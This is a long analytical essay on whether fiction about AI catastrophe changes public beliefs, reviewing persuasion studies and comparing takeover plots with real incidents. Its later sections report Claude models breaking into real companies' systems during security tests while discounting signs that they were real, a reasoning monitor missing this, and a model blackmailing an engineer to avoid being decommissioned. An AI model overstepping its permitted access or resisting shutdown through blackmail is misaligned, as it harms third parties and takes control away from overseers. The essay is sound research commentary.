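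The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well two hypotheses, that the wording had an effect and that it had none, predicted the results. When they combined both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The difference between the two versions was quite subtle, as it would be in real articles, and reading human-like descriptions of AI every day for years might have a larger effect than reading them once.

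The remaining 97 people read a packet of explicit warnings labeled "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic risks and major social harms of AI. One of the articles compares AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

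The first of these results is more convincing than the second. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers after the warnings only with their earlier answers, and had no comparison group that read something else. For safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so the later questions might have drawn more doubtful answers anyway. Neither problem seems likely to explain a Bayes factor of 147,000. However, people who have just read several pages of warnings can easily guess what the researchers expect them to say about AI's effect on society.

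The result for loss of control, which matters more for takeover stories, was inconclusive. One statement was that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Surprisingly, reading a packet called "Doomsday" didn't clearly make people more likely to agree with statements like this. With only 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest change. The articles also covered several kinds of harm, and people can decide that AI is bad for society without having a view on whether humans could turn it off.

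### Filling in the machine's mind

The warnings may also have made people describe AI in more human terms. Before and after reading, participants wrote a few sentences about a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A language model counted the human-like expressions, and the researchers checked its work. The count rose among those who had read the warnings.

Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this rise strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, and by common standards anything below 3 is weak. Someone who began 50% sure of the effect should end up about 73% sure. In the next paragraph, they describe a Bayes factor of 2.89 as weak evidence, so either the 2.67 or the word "strong" must be a mistake. The study also had no comparison group, so people may have used more human-like language simply because they were describing the same sort of picture a second time.

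If the effect is real, warnings about AI could encourage readers to picture a humanlike mind even when the writer hasn't described one. The Corion experiments offer much stronger evidence of this. In the first, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read about the other one, although neither description said whether it had feelings. So people who watch a machine pursue a goal on its own may well assume that it feels something, and then remember the story as one about a machine that woke up.

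Stating explicitly whether a machine has feelings seems to greatly weaken the effect of its autonomy on perceived sentience. That effect was large in the first experiment, with a *d* of 1.30. In the third and fourth, where people also read whether Corion had feelings, it works out at only about 0.25. But those participants read seven plain facts about Corion's feelings, and few novelists or film-makers would include that much explanation. Even "Writing Doom" has only a short exchange about genes on the subject.

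The two studies suggest that a writer can leave out the awakening without losing much of the fear, as long as the machine clearly acts for itself, as Clippy and Sable do when they copy themselves to computers their makers don't control. The studies also suggest that writers needn't worry much that each "wants" or "decides" will change what readers think of AI, although such words might still mislead readers about how a particular machine works. Neither study included a character like HAL, whose voice and song invite people to imagine a mind much more strongly than a few human-like verbs do. Other researchers have separately tested whether a whole story changes what people believe about AI.

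## Do stories and games change what people believe about AI risk?

A story about AI can make people more worried, change their account of how the danger would arise, or make them more willing to support action against it. It can have one of these effects without the others. Someone might come out of *Terminator 2* more worried but also convinced that an AI is safe until it wakes up. Someone else might finish *Universal Paperclips* understanding why a machine without feelings could be dangerous, yet still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people in focus groups of American conservatives and liberals supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

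The account of the danger matters most here because it distinguishes these works from awakening plots, but researchers have measured it least. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to play *Universal Paperclips* or watch "Writing Doom" and then asked them how an AI might cause a disaster. When Suzy Shepherd released *Seat at the Table*, she wrote that it is always hard to gauge a film's effect, especially on people who know little about AI. She asked viewers to show it to such people and report back, as some had done for "Writing Doom". A film-maker can learn from those reports which scenes confuse people, but they come from viewers who liked the film enough to show it to somebody.

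Groves and Green gathered 377 findings from 77 experiments on persuasion by narrative radio, television and film. But the nearest evidence on AI comes from pictures, short arguments, very short stories, a public talk and a writing program.

### Getting lost in a story

The usual explanation of how stories persuade is narrative transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a combination of mental imagery, emotion and focused attention, and introduces a questionnaire to measure it. After reading, people rate statements about their experience, and those whose minds wandered score lower. In the paper's first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its main characters. That could partly be because people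 are more easily absorbed in a story they already agree with.

Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research since then, list reduced resistance to persuasion as an effect of transportation. A reader who is picturing events has less attention left for arguing with them. This would help a writer whose audience thinks AI catastrophe is silly, but it would help the writers of *Terminator 2* just as much.

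Stories may have less of an advantage in teaching people how AI could be dangerous. Pooled results from 14 studies show that a single story changes attitudes and intentions more than a non-narrative message does, both immediately and later, but that the two change beliefs about equally. What people think an AI would do to cause a disaster is a belief, so a plain explanation of misalignment might teach it as well as a short story would.

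Comparing different kinds of work is also difficult. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* reports a study in which 125 people got either a text or a film version of the same story. Their answers to Green and Brock's questions grouped together differently in the two formats, so a higher score for a film doesn't show that it was more absorbing than a text. A clicker game would be even harder to score because it has so little to picture.

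### How much more do people worry?

Plain arguments have little effect on worry about AI, judging by AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* In its main poll, 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one of eleven short texts and estimated it again. About 65% gave the same answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If the texts had no effect, a split at least this uneven (100 people up, 75 down) would still occur about one time in 15.

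One of the eleven texts was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, presenting it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. So people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds, and the same caution applies when contest judges or enthusiastic commenters call a film persuasive.

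An earlier round of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused this, since estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. "Writing Doom" is full of counterarguments, but Max and Gail answer most of them. A reader commenting on the poll suggested testing a version that follows each counterargument with a reply.

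Longer and more professional material seems to change beliefs more. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) surveyed 500 American and Dutch people who read a news article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by almost five points more than articles did. But the study had no comparison group, since everyone saw something alarming. The videos and articles also had different content, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the video format.

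The largest shifts among newcomers come from a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the same 89 people's answers before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

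The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer at all. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answers and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers, and two lowered them.

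Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no control group. The audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title and had started out ten times as pessimistic as the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey. Forty people answered only the first set of questions, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. Kestin and Soares also asked only after the talk how much people had known before it. People who had just changed their minds might well decide they hadn't known much, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

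Unlike these three studies, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories. Tabi Ward led the study as an honours thesis. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one.

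Every story raised concern, and those with an individual victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 on the study's measure. In a statistical analysis, how vivid readers found the story explained the difference. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was also the only one about a hypothetical future, so events may not need to have happened to alarm people. But most of the stories were about people misusing AI or systems working badly, and none featured a machine that was dangerous because it pursued its goal well.

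Stories about that kind of machine rarely have individual victims. *Universal Paperclips* has none, almost everyone dies in *AI 2027* but readers meet none of them, and the characters in "Writing Doom" are all alive at the end. Williamson's Underhill is an exception. If Ward's result holds for longer works, writers could easily fix this by including individual victims, though the gain might be small.

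### Do people form a different account of the danger?

Questionnaires about AI risk rarely distinguish between a machine that wakes up and one that is good at its job. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest, with a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Participants rated nine statements before and after a short reading. Before the reading, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

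Field assigned one of four readings at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Field chose Aschenbrenner's piece because it was a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future, so it is the closest of the four to a takeover scenario. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's piece raised concern no more than the *Wired* article did.

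Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, and most messages have effects far smaller than that. AI experts are also hard to persuade because they already have views on the subject. When Field asked what was wrong with the reading, one replied that it was "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

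Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. One statement, which 51% agreed with, was that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. A person could agree because they accept Omohundro's argument about the chess machine, or because they expect the machine to become conscious and want to live. Open-ended answers distinguish these reasons much better. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI will develop its own consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies.

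In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about new agents came next, including one about competent agents whose goals don't match ours, which is nearly the plot of the paperclip maximizer. But this ranking only shows how much people's worry rose, because nobody asked them afterwards whether they now pictured the danger differently.

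Focus groups hint at how people respond to a new example. In July 2026, Engagious tried to make AI catastrophe seem plausible by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August, it replaced the warnings with a true story about an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, many were horrified, and catastrophe stopped seeming far-fetched to them.

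They also began to mention films in which machines come to life and attack people, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*. So a real case with no awakening in it reminded people of films that mostly have machines with minds. But the August script had itself mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so this is weak evidence that people understood the case through those films. Engagious also doesn't report what people said about the films. Someone who mentioned HAL might have meant that the model had come alive, or just that it had stopped doing what it was told.

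### Does fiction make people want to act?

Political scientists and communication researchers have been studying support for action longer. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Before answering, some saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator robot and a picture of Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw friendly household robots, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, or no picture. Participants also read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, one saying that it could end humanity, both or neither.

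The pictures made no clear difference by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence supported AI 0.18 points more than those who read the frightening one. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful one came with Alexa and Siri. That 0.48-point gap is less impressive than it looks because there were 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would usually put about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest.

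The experiment is better evidence about illustrations in news articles than about the films, because participants saw a logo rather than a story. Most of them had probably known about the Terminator for decades, so they learned nothing new from a picture of it.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to measure the films' effect in a 2018 study, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. A randomly chosen half answered the film questions first, as a reminder of what they had seen. Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition.

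Young and Carpenter didn't show anyone a film, and in their result about fans they randomly assigned only the reminder. People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways that affect their views on weapons, and other surveys have found that they are more favourable to AI in general. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their objections in their own words.

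Fiction can affect political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce political trust or people's sense that they could make a difference. But a dystopia usually has a regime for its heroes to fight, and the paperclip machine story doesn't. *AI 2027* and the contest games about regulators and founders at least include people whose decisions the audience might want to change.

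*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case against telling people about extinction at all. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, led the study. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

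Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people might reject such messages. Reminders of death make them defensive, they have no personal experience to relate the danger to, and they underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. A novel might solve the second problem by giving readers a character who experiences the danger, and a clicker game might solve the third because it is built on exponential growth.

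The test can't show that messages about extinction fail, because choosing the best and worst of four only ranks them, and one message has to come last even if all 18 would make people act. Nobody had to sign or send anything. The music text in the AI Impacts poll is also a reason not to treat what people find compelling as a measure of what moves them. A single sentence about extinction has none of the explanation that a half-hour film can provide, so the result is better evidence for choosing a campaign slogan than a plot.

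### Does taking part do more than reading?

*Universal Paperclips* makes its player do the harm, and most people would guess that this has more effect than reading about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the best recent test of the effect of taking part in a story in *The As-If Machine*. Their program asks about a person's circumstances and writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupts that person's life. The person continues the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

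One experiment randomly split 1,007 Americans into three groups. The first spent about six minutes using a program to write about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The third used the program to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The other experiment, with 894 people, replaced the funding cuts with a cyberattack on satellites and the cancer story with a scenario from a NATO workshop.

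The table gives the advantage of writing a personal story, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the problem feels | Reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the problem feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

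An effect of 0.54 is large for seven minutes of writing. It means a random writer would be more supportive than a random reader about 65% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the effect on policy was weaker for science funding because people already had firm opinions about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the two years before the study. AI gets a lot of coverage too, so it may now be more like science funding.

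The results for closeness are less surprising than they look, because one of the questions about science funding was whether people could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them personally, and the writers had just spent six minutes imagining it. The two groups also differed in more than whether they wrote or read, since the girl in the other story had benefited from science instead of suffering from cuts. The satellite experiment is a fairer comparison because both groups got an account of what an attack would do to everyday life.

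These numbers are not evidence that *Universal Paperclips* changes what its players believe. The program seems to have worked by connecting a problem to the writer's own life. Absorption in the story added almost nothing beyond that, and people's sense of control over the story was unrelated to their support for policy. Lantz's game absorbs players and gives them control, but it leaves out their own lives completely. A game modelled on these experiments would have players play themselves on the day their bank, pharmacy and employer all start taking instructions from an AI that has no use for them.

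Such a game could also distract players from the policy it is about. Some participants said they had become so interested in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about superintelligence would presumably get that complaint more often. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted until the next day.

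### An experiment that would settle it

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose randomly assigning people to controlled versions of a future and measuring how they respond. They think researchers have avoided such experiments because it is hard to make them valid. Beliefs about AI risk are easier to study this way than most topics, because the aim is to measure how a story affects people now, not to predict how they would behave in the future it depicts.

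The experiment needs four groups:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Awakening story | A system that manages hospital waiting lists becomes self-aware, resents its managers' plan to replace it and turns on them |
| Matched story | The same system never changes. It blocks its replacement because that would lengthen the lists, and it shortens them by making sure fewer people live long enough to join |
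| Plain argument | An explanation of why a system could do this, with no characters or plot |
| Control | A story of the same length about a shipwreck |

The two AI stories should have the same characters, deaths and final scene, and differ only in the few hundred words that explain why the machine acts. Pilot readers would check that the stories are equally absorbing and vivid. Four writers should each produce a pair, because the result from a single pair might depend on the writer's skill. Everything should be text so that the transportation scores are comparable.

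People would report how much they already know about AI risk in a separate survey some weeks before the reading. After reading, they would first answer an open question: "If an advanced AI ever caused a catastrophe, how would it most likely come about?" This question would come before any ratings, because the ratings could suggest answers. Two coders who don't know what each person read would then apply the three questions used to classify plots. For example, they would classify "It would realize it was alive and see us as a threat" as requiring an awakening, but not "It would do what we asked in a way that killed us."

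Some readers will repeat the plot, so the survey also needs problems that the stories don't cover. Participants could read about an AI that runs a port and say what would be a sign of danger. They could also be told that engineers have proved a very powerful AI has no feelings or awareness, and say how much safer that makes it. Anyone who has understood that an AI can be dangerous just by pursuing its goals competently should answer that it makes little difference. Participants would then rate how worried they are and how much they support several policies. Finally, they could give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for AI regulation or to one that campaigns against it.

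Three months later, the same people would answer the open question again in a survey that doesn't mention the stories. If 15% of those who read the awakening story then described a danger that doesn't need an awakening, compared with 22% of those who read the matched story, the study would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a third of participants dropped out, it would have to start with 720 per group, or 2,880 altogether. Paying everyone for half an hour, and those who return for another ten minutes, would cost about $29,000 at the $16.50 an hour that Hou and colleagues budgeted for their readers, plus the recruiting company's fees. That would probably be less than the prize money for *Superintelligence Imagined*.

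If both stories raise worry equally but only the matched story changes people's accounts, writers can drop the awakening without reducing worry. If the plain argument changes accounts just as much, the case for fiction depends on its ability to attract attention, which a study that pays its readers can't measure. Readers of the matched story might also describe a machine that woke up, even though none does in the text. That would mean that leaving out the awakening isn't enough and that writers have to rule it out explicitly.

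*Universal Paperclips* needs a separate test because no story matches it closely enough to compare the two. Half the participants could play it for an hour with their screens recorded, and each of the others could watch one player's recording. Both groups would see the same events, so any difference in their answers three months later would come from playing the game rather than watching it.

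## Do the plots match the way real AI systems fail?

A story can replace one mistaken belief about AI with another. Someone who thought an AI was safe until it woke up might finish *Universal Paperclips* expecting an AI that never changes its goal and takes over all at once. As of late 2026, there are enough documented failures of real AI systems to check whether the new belief is more accurate.

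The plots usually assume one system with one fixed goal, power that grows too fast for anyone to respond, and a single event, such as the release of the HypnoDrones, that decides the outcome. Branwen's Clippy fits all three assumptions. Other works relax some of them. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has several goals and a Chinese counterpart, and Williamson's humanoids take over through free trials and contracts.

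### Break-ins during a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, the model was given a made-up scenario and told to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

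In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, outside systems installed it, and the model got into a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation. Anthropic then reran the model from points partway through the incident, adding clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but discounted it when it had a task to finish.

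Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. It rarely questioned this assumption. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept going. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

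Anthropic describes the misbehaviour as recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between copies and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic is assessing its own product, however, and has already changed its account once. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because it had taken the models' stated beliefs at face value. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate.

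A faulty set-up also can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### How the incidents compare with the plots

The incidents support these works on the point that separates them from awakening plots. In Anthropic's account, the models did harm while working on tasks that people had given them, and nothing in the account depends on a model becoming conscious or resenting anyone. The first two of the three questions therefore have the same answers as for the paperclip machine. A person who had learned from "Writing Doom" that a machine can be dangerous without a grievance would have found these incidents easier to understand than a person expecting something like Skynet.

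Mythos 5 even pursued a very small instrumental goal. At one point it needed to pay for something and went looking for money, which nobody had asked it to obtain. Clippy steals money for the same reason but keeps accumulating it, whereas Mythos 5 sought money for only one step and stopped looking when it found a free alternative.

*WarGames* is probably the closest match in fiction. Its computer, Joshua, doesn't distinguish a simulated war from a real one. When Mythos 5 found signs that it was on the real internet, it noted several times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

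The third question, whether the machine does harm by succeeding, is harder to answer. Breaking into the systems took skill, but the models were wrong about where they were or what they were allowed to attack. Such errors of judgement count as malfunctions under the test, and a model with better judgement would have stopped. However, the errors all favoured continuing the task, which random mistakes wouldn't do.

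Anthropic also recreated the most serious situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. This drop is only weak evidence against plots like that of the paperclip machine, which gets more dangerous as it gets smarter. Anthropic thinks the improvement came from changes in training, and the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

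The biggest difference is how long the goals lasted. Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of work, and Anthropic found no sign that any model was planning for anything afterwards. Agent-4 and Sable hide what they are doing, but these models left a record of their reasoning and actions. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. After reading the model's reasoning, the monitor also concluded that nothing was real. Few of the plots include an overseer who is fooled by a machine that isn't hiding anything.

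### A character instead of a goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that predictions of inevitable disaster wrongly assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complicated.

The reason lies in how companies build them. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a vast amount of human writing. To continue a story in which a woman asks a colleague to recommend her for a job that he also wants, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. It thus learns to produce a wide range of characters, real and fictional. Further training then draws out and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this character's traits largely determine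 how the finished system behaves.

Their theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the assistant more like that sort of character. A related paper, *The Assistant Axis*, reports that models can drift away from their usual helpful character and then behave in harmful or bizarre ways.

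Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which said it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as "making paperclips". They think it extremely unlikely that anything in its later training rewarded such a goal. The model apparently gave this answer because making paperclips is the secret goal an AI has in stories. A chatbot that appears to have this goal may therefore only be reproducing what Bostrom's readers have written.

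A machine that behaves like a character can still be dangerous. Amodei suggests that it might copy the rebellious AIs of science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players. Six months after Amodei published the video game example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems while treating them as part of an exercise.

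The objection may also weaken as AI systems change. In a summary of the theory by Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond those of the character, and whether longer and more intensive training will make models less like characters. Amodei notes that systems become more coherent as companies build them for longer tasks. A future system could therefore resemble the paperclip machine more than today's systems do.

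Defenders can reply that the plots illustrate a principle and don't predict a design. A physics teacher who draws a slope without friction isn't claiming that such slopes exist. A machine with only one goal likewise makes it easy to see that a capable system can harm whatever its goal leaves out. Amodei comes close to this reply when he writes, "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He argues that intelligence, independent action, coherence and poor controllability are dangerous enough in combination.

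The incidents strengthen this reply, since a goal that lasted less than two days was enough to lead a model to attack real companies. But the reply doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which set out to make predictions. The principle also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Losing control without an event

These works mostly leave out a kind of catastrophe in which no single system takes over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems that run society, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one way this could happen, in which capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It classifies the danger as unintentional and caused by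 many systems, with no single event behind it.

This catastrophe needs no awakening, and it doesn't fit the second question either. Suppose a bank's AI decides on loans, a retailer's AI does the hiring and a ministry's AI drafts the regulations. None is misaligned, because each does exactly what its owner wants, but people might still end up with no income and no say in anything. The harm comes from all these decisions together and from competition, which puts any owner who stops at a disadvantage.

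Incident records can't show how likely a slow loss of human influence is, because it might never produce an incident anyone could investigate. A break-in, by contrast, has a date, a victim and a transcript to examine. Someone who learned about AI from paperclip stories might watch the leading laboratories carefully for a rogue machine and miss the slow loss of influence.

The gradual scenarios have critics too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that two of them assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because large numbers of people who have lost their jobs but can still vote could well interrupt it. A slow catastrophe gives people time to respond, so any scenario that ends badly needs a reason why they don't.

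A few of the older stories come close. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" make Underhill's business worthless before they forbid him anything, and in "Friendship is Optimal" the services people rely on disappear as their neighbours leave. But both stories have a single mind behind the events, which gives the reader someone to blame. Bostrom's good-story bias probably explains the remaining mismatch, since a thriller needs a villain and a climax. A family saga could show this kind of failure better, with three generations who each hand over a little more control for sensible reasons.

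### Did the stories teach the machines?

If models learn characters from human writing, stories about dangerous AI may affect the thing they describe. Branwen imagined this in the Clippy story.

The best-known real example is a test in which Claude handled a company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to decommission Claude, and that the man responsible for this was having an affair. Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. In one version, Claude's main goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was decommissioned. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument about the chess machine.

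The model may have worked out that staying switched on would serve its goal, or it may have treated the emails as the start of a thriller and continued the plot. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, favour the second explanation. In a related test, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. A different name changes which character the model is playing without changing which actions would serve the goal. The rate was still quite high when the name was Claude.

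News coverage of the findings then focused on fiction. Leistner's (2026) article for Euronews was titled *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues add that nearly all of the safety training for that generation of models consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They think this gap left the model to fall back on what it had learned from human writing, most likely including science fiction. If they are right, better safety training could have prevented the blackmail without any change to the fiction.

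In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such writing directly. They trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL. Two more got the ordinary text with about 1% computer-written documents added. These showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

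The models then answered thousands of questions, each with one well-behaved and one misaligned choice. An AI had written the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. In one question, based on Agent-4's work in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to design a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly follows its own. The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had also gone through the usual training as assistants, and the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

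| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 51% in the third row doesn't show that the model prefers to misbehave. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in a short stage at the end of the initial training, the figures rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook ones. Text about misaligned AI can clearly make a model choose to misbehave more often, at least if it comes late enough in training.

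In the last column, however, the model that had seen bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. The models with late bad examples remained worse than the ordinary one, at 43%. These results are weak grounds for concluding that people should stop writing stories about dangerous AI, especially since adding good examples worked much better than filtering out the bad ones.

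The models were also small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Choosing between two written options is very different from acting for hours with real tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Very little of this evidence is about fiction alone. The added documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed factual writing about AI along with the stories. Tice and colleagues did test fiction separately, using old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar label for a name. Both had much less effect than the targeted documents. Most of the words in long stories describe scenery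 and other characters, and the small models may not have been able to apply a lesson from a story to a question about sabotaging a laboratory.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with larger models. They trained Claude models on stories about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That second result can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the model was also trained on the other documents.

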